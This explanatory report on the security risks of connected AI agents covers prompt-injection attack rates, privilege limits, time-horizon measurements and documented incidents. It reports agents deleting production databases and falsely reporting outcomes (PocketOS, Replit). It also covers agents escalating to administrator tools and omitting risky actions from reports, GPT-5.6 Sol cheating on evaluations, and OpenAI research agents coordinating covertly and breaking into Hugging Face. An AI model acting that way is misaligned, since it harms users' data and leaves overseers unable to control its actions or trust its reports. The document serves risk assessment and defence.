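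These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that make the user's real request more prominent in the prompt had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but over 95% of the adaptive ones succeeded against them. Against a model specially trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The attack beat three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of cases, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded on every case.

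An ordinary phishing email won't have a 95% success rate. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and sometimes gave their program feedback that a criminal wouldn't normally have, such as the detector's confidence score. They were testing whether each defence could fail, not how much work it would take. They also think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. But a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will hold when someone skilled keeps trying.

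### Rates for the models of 2026

Developers now train their models to resist injection, and some publish the results. Anthropic publishes its results in *system cards*, the safety documents that accompany its models. VentureBeat took figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the February 2026 card and for Opus 4.8 from the May card. For Claude Opus 5, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a newer test that Anthropic developed with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The test uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed.

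Gray Swan has also begun publishing its own comparisons of models from many developers, which it says it pays for itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the results.

| Model and setting | What the rate counts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no added safeguards | One attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
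| The same | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| The same, with safeguards | At least one success in 200 attempts | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 in a browser, no safeguards | One attempt | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| The same, with safeguards | One attempt | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 5 | One attempt | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Opus 5 | At least one success in 15 attempts | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
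| GPT-5.6 Sol | At least one success in 15 attempts | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | At least one success in 15 attempts | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | At least one success in 15 attempts | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The rows come from several different tests, so small differences between them mean little. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol is even harder to compare. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own score for resisting instructions in outside content, which implies that the model failed in about 2.9% of cases on the company's test.

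The choice of model clearly matters, though. With 15 tries, an attacker succeeds about forty times as often against Nemotron, an *open-weight* model that anyone can download and run, as against Gemini 4 Argon. The setting matters too. An attacker could usually hijack Opus 4.6 through a screen, but all 200 attempts against the same model failed in a restricted coding environment.

The success rate for one attempt doesn't reliably predict the rate for many. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Opus 4.6 on a screen, that formula gives practically 100% after 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6%. For Opus 5, it gives 3.0% after 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 2.0%. This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In a few, the attacker gets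 through quickly, while in others the model holds out however often the attacker tries. A company can't tell from the average how easy its own assistant is to attack.

### Whether training will solve it

Attack success rates are falling, and developers attribute this to training. On Anthropic's current test, the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the browser version of Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. OpenAI has trained a model to attack its other models, so that it can find weaknesses and train against them before release. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already score so high on the common robustness tests that the tests no longer tell good models apart.

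This progress makes a casual attack much less likely to work, but a model can get a top score on a test and still be vulnerable to attacks that the test leaves out. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic safety check the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, instead of asking the user before each action. An outside firm ran 72 injection scenarios against it, ten times each, and none succeeded. Rehberger then tried his own attack. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that it worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time, though on a small sample. Rehberger's planted website made the harmful route the convenient one without ever telling the model to do anything harmful.

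Training on more attacks doesn't always help either. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model, then retrained it separately on each tool's successful attacks, 7,132 from one and 4,282 from the other. When the researchers tried new attacks on 40 known weak spots, the attacks succeeded on 19 at worst for the model trained on the larger collection, compared with 11 for the other. The model trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the team's four set-ups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording the same few tricks, so the model learned to resist those and not much else.

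The team then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques. This produced models that were fooled by AgentDojo's fixed attacks less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the weak spots. PromptArmor, the company behind the Antigravity attack, claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider in *FrontierBreach*. It sells protection against such attacks, so its claim needs the same caution as a developer's.

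Even a low success rate can let many attacks through. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* discusses a 1% rate that Anthropic measured against an adaptive attacker, and describes it as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. At that rate, about 100 of every 10,000 hostile messages that criminals send to assistants will succeed. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, about 20 would succeed, whereas a parameterised query would let none through. The messages cost almost nothing to send, and criminals can spread them across every company that uses the same assistant.

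If 1% of attacks succeed, a small firm whose assistant reads 50 hostile messages a year should expect one success every two years. The firm may reasonably accept that if the assistant can only summarise public web pages, but it probably shouldn't if the assistant can pay invoices. Better training reduces how often attacks succeed, but what a successful attacker can do still depends on the model's tools and credentials. Checks outside the model can limit this. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tries to do so by comparing each tool call with what the user asked for.

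### Lowering the model's privileges to the author's

The NCSC's other rule, which covers those tools and credentials, is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. David C, who takes the rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, calls it attractively simple. A stranger who emails the company has no right to open its shared files or make payments, so a model reading that email should have no access to tools that do these things.

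The rule can still leave the model some access. A customer who writes to the online shop about a missing parcel may see their own order and ask for a refund. The model reading that message can be allowed to do the same, but not to see other customers' orders. If the prompt contains text by several people, the rule only works if the model is limited to what the least privileged of them may do, because it can't keep their instructions apart. The limit also has to last as long as that person's text stays in the prompt.

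This rule would have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot could have answered from an outsider's email or from internal files, but not from both in the same prompt. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's fixes reportedly included options that stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts, which partly achieves the same separation.

The rule makes assistants much less useful. The Record quotes someone who proposed such a rule as conceding that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Many people want an assistant so that it can read a customer's question, look up the answer in the company's files and reply. The rule also depends on knowing who wrote the text. Like Meta's option of accepting mail only from trusted senders, it can fail if an attacker takes over a colleague's mailbox. It can also fail if an employee pastes a web page into a shared document,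 because the stranger's words then appear to be the employee's. Even then, the attacker can make the assistant do only what that employee could do, which for most employees is far less than the assistant could do with all its access.

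## Assessing damage when nobody attacks

An assistant with only its employee's permissions can still cause serious damage, because employees are allowed to delete things. On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. No outsider had planted any text, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

### PocketOS, April 2026

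Both companies have published accounts, and each has an interest in blaming the other. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* a little over 30 hours after the deletion. Railway, which hosted the database, replied with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

They agree on the main events. PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in *staging*, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway *volume*, the storage that holds a database's files. The deletion required a credential, and the agent found a token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains, but it also worked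 for deleting volumes. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, which deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

The volume held production data, the live records that customers were using. Railway's backups of the volume disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

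Railway later recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware reports that the recovery was apparently complete. Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, and that the old API route had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Some records of the case are out of date or imprecise. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still mentions significant data loss, and the entry is dated 27 April. Crane and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page both put the deletion on 24 April.

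The two companies disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token gives full control and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab says that Railway does offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. Either way, the token could do far more than manage domains. The Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote that the developer had given the model access to production, but in both first-hand accounts the agent found the token on its own. The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, criticised Crane for storing such a token with his code. Crane replies, in effect, that he would never have stored it there had he known what it could do.

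It is less clear why the agent deleted the volume. When Crane asked, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also quoted a rule against destructive commands in git (a program that tracks versions of code) unless the user asks for them. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model produces an explanation after the event in the same way as any other text. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises similar caution about details that came from the chatbot. The request itself is much better evidence, since both companies published the same command.

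### Replit, July 2025

The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted was about git commands and didn't mention storage volumes. In an earlier case, the instructions were much harder to misunderstand. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds applications from requests in ordinary language. He had declared a "code and action freeze" and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. Another directive was to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The agent deleted the live database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), it held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

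The agent then told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page describes this claim as incorrect and adds that the agent had reportedly made up test results and data. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent instead of looking for the feature, so the false answer also did some harm.

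Most of the story comes from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the main point. In a post that *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites, he wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database". So the agent could change production data while working on the development version, and Lemkin's freeze did not remove that access.

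### Three causes to check separately

The two cases have three causes between them, and a company would fix each in a different way.

| Cause | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Permission wider than the task | A token for managing domains could delete volumes | An agent doing development work could delete production data |
| Misread or ignored instruction | The agent went from a routine task to an unrequested deletion | The agent made changes during a freeze |
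| Credential within reach | The token was in an unrelated file | None reported |

If the token had worked only for domains, Railway would have refused the request regardless of the agent's judgment. If Crane had stored the token where the agent couldn't read it, the agent would have had no token to send unless it found another. A company can take both precautions before it connects anything.

Misreading is harder to prevent. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 76 of them the agent pursued the wrong goal, for instance deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50 it took the right kind of action on too many files. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. In 27 the agent used a tool incorrectly. One tried to delete a file named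 "~" and wiped the user's home folder, because "~" stands for that folder on the command line.

Explicit instructions failed in 56 of the reports. In 38 of these, the model had the instruction and ignored it. In 28, the instruction was no longer in the prompt, because the software shortens long sessions to make room for new text. Some reports involved both. A rule the user gives in the morning may therefore no longer reach the model by the afternoon, and a better model alone can't fix this.

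Written limits still help. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested whether agents given harmless tasks took actions the user had not authorised. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises the test, which used 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt included a sentence stating what it was allowed to touch, but did so at a rate of 17.1% when that sentence was missing. A company should write that sentence. But similar instructions did not stop Lemkin's agent, and one test without violations doesn't show that an instruction is as reliable as withholding the permission.

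### How often agents choose a stronger tool than they need

An agent may also have several tools that could each do the job, some with much broader powers than others. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests which ones agents pick, using 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, including business, healthcare, databases and computer infrastructure. Each task came with six tools, three with narrow permissions and three with broad ones, and any of the six could complete the task alone. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool was sufficient, because an agent with no adequate narrow tool would be right to use a broad one.

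The researchers also made every narrow tool fail the first time the agent called it, with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. A second call to the same tool worked, and the broad tools worked immediately. An agent had five turns, and the researchers counted a case against it if it used a broad tool before trying every narrow one it had.

In one task, a user asked an agent running Qwen3-4B, a small model, to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent called the normal enrolment tool and was told that the service was briefly unavailable and that it should retry. It then called an administrator's tool that forced the entry through and bypassed the usual constraints, although two other normal tools were available.

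Yang and colleagues tested eleven models. They report overall rates for the two worst, and the rates for the other nine can be calculated from their breakdown by type of risk. The last three columns cover three of the five types.

| Model | All 544 tasks | Took administrator-level powers | Bypassed a safety check | Affected more people or systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 83.5% | 87.1% | 37.4% |
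| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 72.7% | 74.1% | 28.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 24.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.6% | 49.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 42.4% | 45.7% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 37.4% | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 27.3% | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.4% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 12.9% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
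| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

More than 90% of GPT-5.2's unnecessary uses of a broad tool came after a temporary error. It chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 of the 544 tasks, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one narrow tool and in another 35 after trying two. Infrastructure tasks, in which a broad tool can do a lot of damage, had some of the highest rates of unnecessary use, such as 46.4% for DeepSeek.

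Every narrow tool in the test failed at first, so the rates would be lower in a system whose tools rarely fail. The researchers also described all the tools neutrally, without saying that any was dangerous, and gave the models permission to use all of them. The broad tools completed the tasks, so the percentages don't show how often using them would cause harm. The test didn't include newer models such as Opus 5. It does show that a model can't be relied on to choose the narrower tool unprompted.

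Yang and colleagues instructed three small Qwen models to prefer narrow permissions, avoid elevated ones and retry at the same level before moving up. The models then used unnecessarily broad tools somewhat less often, but the instructions helped less once the narrow tools had started failing. Ordinary safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, didn't reliably reduce the use of broad tools either. One method cut a Qwen model's score for carrying out harmful requests from 41.9% to 6.7%, but raised its use of unnecessarily broad tools from 50.4% to 60.7%.

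The researchers then trained the small models on this problem, first with worked examples and then by rewarding them for finishing tasks with narrow tools. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The other two ended at 39.7% and 18.9%, and all three kept at least 95% of their scores on general tests. This is a real improvement, but the training used the same rule as the test, in which a narrow tool always works on the second call, so the models may partly have learned that retrying works in this simulation. Even after training, the best model used a broad tool unnecessarily in almost a fifth of the tasks. Removing the broad tools would have made this impossible.

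### What agents do when something breaks

The PocketOS deletion also began with an ordinary error. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) at Cornell University created such errors on purpose, with no attacker involved. They gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file, but the file was missing, the web page was unavailable or the agent lacked the necessary permission. They ran four agent programs on eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

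In 1,244 of the 1,920 runs with an error (about 65%), the agent took at least one action that the researchers rated medium or high risk. One agent that lacked permission to read a file searched the computer, learned from a log that it could act as administrator, and used that access to print the whole environment. The output contained the secret value from the file and the researchers' own OpenAI key. Across all models, agents left about half of these risky actions out of their final reports to the user.

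The 65% includes guessing at web addresses and emailing a site's owner without being asked, as well as destructive actions. A language model did the rating, although its severity ratings agreed with the experts' 89% of the time. Some tasks were impossible as set, so the right response was to stop and say so.

Jha and colleagues found that five of their 13 kinds of risky behaviour became more common as OpenAI's models became more capable, whereas the small models did worst in Yang and colleagues' test. The results probably differ because the tasks did. Yang's agents could always succeed with a narrow tool, and more capable models were more likely to keep trying narrow tools. When a task can't be finished in a permitted way, a more capable model is better at finding a way that isn't permitted.

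### Why nobody can give a rate

Several groups have collected real incidents, but a company cannot use any of these collections to estimate how often to expect one. That would require the total number of tasks agents did, including those where nothing went wrong, and no public source records it.

The collections also differ in what they count. Zhong and colleagues took most of their 290 reports from GitHub, and others from social media, forums, blogs and a register of software flaws. They confirmed actual harm in 158. The reports name Claude Code 97 times and Gemini 32 times, but this could mean that more people use Claude Code or that its users complain more. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) searched 16,586 GitHub issues about coding models and agents and confirmed 547 as genuine safety problems. That is 3.3% of the issues, a figure that doesn't measure the proportion of tasks that fail.

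*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 events, of which 92 were failures without an attacker. This is a vendor's count, since Kumar and colleagues all work at the software company Anaconda and the project page is on the site of Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products. Real harm followed in 87 of the 92 failures. People rarely publish mistakes that did no harm, so this doesn't mean that 95% of agents' mistakes cause harm. Kumar and colleagues also say that the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates.

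*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases collected by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Of these, 18 came from METR's own evaluations and 24 from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's system cards. The other two were company incidents that METR received anonymously. METR included only the most interesting of its own cases and can't rule out much worse ones that companies missed or didn't report. The list also covers only deliberate acts against the user's intention, such as getting around a safeguard, so it is better evidence of whether a model can act on its own than of accidents.

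Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched posts on X for agents that pursued goals of their own or hid what they did. They found 698 incidents, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026. They told the model that sorted the posts to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, so their total leaves out many plain mistakes. The rise may partly reflect the growing number of people who use agents, although posts on the subject grew only 1.7-fold.

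The collections show that these accidents happen, and how, but a company that wants to know how often they happen has to track its own agent's tasks, including the ones that go well.

### Whether people make the same mistakes

Employees also delete databases by mistake. Railway's API would have carried out the same request if Crane had sent it by accident, and Abdelwahab says it handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from an automated script. An API that destroys a customer's data on one unconfirmed request was dangerous before anybody connected an agent to it. None of the collections compares agents with people doing the same work, so agents may make fewer mistakes per task.

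But a person usually works more slowly, which leaves more time to intervene. Crane could not have stopped a nine-second deletion that he didn't know had started. Someone deleting the volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, while the API deleted it at once. Railway has since given the API the same delay, which helps both people and agents.

Agents also take far more actions than people do. Suppose an engineer makes 5,000 database changes a year and one in 10,000 destroys something, causing an accident every two years on average. If an agent makes 500,000 changes a year and only one in 100,000 destroys something, it causes five accidents a year, although it is ten times as reliable. Many companies also use the same model, so they may all be exposed to the same flaw.

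Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and sometimes makes things worse. Railway has an interest in shifting attention from its API to the agent, but Zhong and colleagues' reports support him. In the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. People also hide mistakes, but a manager can usually ask colleagues what happened. With an agent, the reliable source is the log of its tool calls.

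Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that mention it. This figure is probably too high, because people don't report missing files they never notice. Of the reports that cover recovery, 40% describe a loss that was partly or wholly permanent. Crane got his data back only because Railway had kept copies that he didn't know about.

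## Judging whether the model can act on its own

PocketOS lost its database to a single request. People more often picture dangerous AI as a system that works towards a goal for days without help, which today's assistants can't do reliably. One argument from this weakness is that broad access is safe for now, because a model that loses its way after a few steps can't do much with it. Another is that companies should set limits now, because later models may not have the weakness and access is hard to withdraw once people depend on it.

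Both arguments concern *autonomy*, meaning how long and how well a model can pursue a goal without a person directing or correcting it. If assistants turn out to be more autonomous than people thought, the first argument fails and the second becomes more urgent.

In spring 2023, the Center for AI Safety warned that plugins set a risky precedent for more autonomous systems that might be harder to control. It cited an OpenAI cofounder's earlier remark that POST requests, which plugins could now send, would call for much more caution. Schneier and Sanders wrote in an essay on Schneier on Security that nobody had built language models specifically to operate tools. They compared giving such models sudden access to millions of APIs to letting a toddler loose in a weapons depot. They wanted regulators to consider what an AI system may do autonomously, such as whether it can own property or register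 a business.

The toddler example also shows the flaw in the first argument, because a person's clumsiness is no reason to feel safer when they are wandering around a weapons depot.

### The evidence of 2023

In 2023 there was good reason to think that models couldn't act on their own. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could gather money and computing power, copy itself to other machines and keep running. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 reported that the model was ineffective at this. The test was preliminary, and nobody had trained the model for the tasks.

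The team behind the test, which later became METR, published a fuller study that December. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks that a self-replicating system might need to do. These included finding a password in a computer's files, creating a Bitcoin wallet, sending a targeted phishing message and setting up another language model, according to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023). The agents completed only the easiest tasks, although they made some progress on harder ones.

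Kinniment and colleagues thought this reassurance might not last, because further training, even training unrelated to replication, could make the existing models much better agents. They also said their results couldn't rule out success by the next generation of models, such as one trained with 100 times as much effective computing power.

"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" tests for a much more demanding ability than an approver needs to consider. An agent must complete almost all of the paper's 12 tasks to count as capable of replicating. An agent that fails most of them might still manage the phishing message, so it could still be dangerous to a company that had connected it to a mailbox.

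The other evidence came from early agents that prompted themselves. AutoGPT, a popular program of 2023, took a goal from the user, had a language model write a plan, and carried it out step by step. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* described such agents as in their infancy, poor at long-term planning and prone to repeating mistakes. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an investor's review, described agents that tried to open a tweet, got an authorisation error, and couldn't work out that they might need to log in. On WebArena, a test that uses working websites, the best agent built on GPT-4 completed 10.59% of the tasks.

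Somebody told ChaosGPT, an AutoGPT agent, to destroy humanity. It ran a few Google searches, settled on an old Soviet nuclear weapon, and could do no more than tweet about it. The Center for AI Safety wrote that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to do more. Lack of intelligence has become a weaker protection with each generation of models, while lack of means depends on what people connect the model to.

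### One call needs very little autonomy

The tests of 2023 measured whether a model could keep going through a long series of steps. But a connected assistant can do a lot of harm with one tool call, such as paying a false invoice or sending the customer list to the wrong address. The bank or mail server carries out the request even if the model can't plan any further.

A safety review should worry most about an assistant that can make payments and has poor judgment, but the word "agentic" can hide that risk. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* defines agentic systems as capable of a wide range of actions and reliable enough that a reasonable user could, in certain circumstances, trust them to pursue complex goals. That is a sensible description of a product worth buying, but it excludes the assistant with poor judgment because that assistant isn't reliable enough.

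Less capable models are less reliable, which makes them less likely to cause harm that takes many correct steps in a row, such as replication or the bank theft that Schneier and Sanders imagined, but more likely to cause accidents. If each of 20 steps works 95% of the time, the whole chain works only 36% of the time. In the other 64% of runs, the agent gets at least one step wrong, and a single wrong step can be a deletion.

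Unreliable agents are less worrying when people watch them closely and catch their mistakes. ChatGPT users in 2023 mostly did this, since they saw each plugin call as it happened. People are much less likely to do so with an agent that starts when an email arrives, or one that can delete a database in nine seconds.

### How long a task models can finish

METR publishes the best-known measure of what models can do without help, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled professionals on a set of tasks and run AI agents on the same tasks. They then fit a curve that predicts how often an agent succeeds at tasks of each length, measured by how long the professionals take. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time, and the *80% time horizon* is the length for an 80% success rate.

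The time horizons in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measure how difficult tasks are by how many hours they take a person. METR says a horizon is not how long an agent can act autonomously. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a page on a personal site, lists the values in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, with METR's uncertainty ranges.

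| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

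The 80% column is more useful for deciding what to hand over, and its figures are a quarter to a tenth as long as those in the 50% column. A company that gave Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, 20 software tasks of a little over an hour each should expect about four failures. The models' ranking can also change with the reliability required. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% horizon but a shorter 80% horizon, though the ranges overlap so much that the difference may not be real.

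The two figures also give a rough estimate of the success rate at other task lengths. METR's curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, so the odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*h*/*t*)^*b*, where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* measures how quickly success falls off. The odds at the 80% horizon are 4 to 1, so for Opus 4.6, with horizons of 720 and 70 minutes, (720/70)^*b* = 4 and *b* is about 0.59. The curve gives a success rate of about 56% for a task that takes an expert eight hours, 93% for a ten-minute task and 98% for a one-minute task.

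Deleting a storage volume takes an expert less than a minute. Models are therefore more reliable at the short, well-defined operations that can do the most damage than at the longer work of judging whether to carry them out. The estimate for one minute is rough because METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which it says would require many more very short tasks and could be distorted by a few broken ones.

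Failures are also spread unevenly across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that has watched an agent do one job well ten times has therefore learned a lot about how it handles that job, but little about whether it can do a different one.

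### What the horizons leave out

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber-security. Each is self-contained, with instructions clear enough for a program to check the result. Real work usually depends on earlier conversations and knowledge that nobody wrote down. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Its two-hour tasks are ones that a new employee could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the project.

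The results also vary a lot between fields. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar growth from very different starting points, and now expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 12-hour horizon on software tasks is therefore very weak evidence of an agent's horizon on bookkeeping.

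The measure is reaching its upper limit. Metavert reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Shorter estimates look more reliable. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated 14 models, and the new figures generally fell within the old ranges of uncertainty (METR, 2026). But the table has no models added after 8 May 2026, so it leaves out the strongest models that companies can now connect.

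One of those newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard set-up. It sometimes used bugs in the test to find out what the hidden checks were looking for. In June, METR (2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are dropped, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

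METR still judged, partly from other scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly puts the model below the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement, although it rates the model High for cyber-security and for biological and chemical risk. METR added that it thinks the risk of a catastrophic loss of control from current models is limited more by their capability than by their good behaviour. This is the most careful current version of the claim that models can't yet act on their own, but it covers only catastrophes. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post under their agreement, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

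METR also wrote on 26 June that the cheating was a partly good sign, because OpenAI had noticed similar behaviour in its own monitoring and reported it. According to OpenAI's later account, its agents gained administrator rights on one of the company's internal servers that same day, and nobody yet understood what they were doing there.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. In many of the training environments, OpenAI gave the agents no internet access and no way to talk to each other, but they could install software from an internal server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first left a message for others on that server on 12 May, and the first unintended internet access was on 26 May.

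An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity brought the server down. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which wiped the messages. The people leading that work didn't know how significant the messages were, so OpenAI restarted its cyber-security tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

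One of the tests was ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software and bring back a hidden code as proof. On 8 July an agent stuck on its task asked for help through the rebuilt server, and other agents found the message. The agents then searched outside OpenAI. On 9 July one took control of an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

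METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI's offices, reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records.

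The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some also copied private test data into a public dataset. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. An internal security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and it told the public on 21 July.

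Nobody had asked the agents to do any of this, and they gained nothing from it. They already had the hidden codes for their tasks, but they had read the test's published description and assumed the scorer would also check how they got the codes. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions online, though it also describes their fixation on the scorer.

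### Evasion or a badly built test

An agent may cross a boundary because the people running a test left a way out or gave it the wrong idea of what it was allowed to touch. It may also cross one despite every indication that what lies beyond is off limits, and perhaps hide what it did. A correctly built test removes the first problem but only makes the second kind of violation harder.

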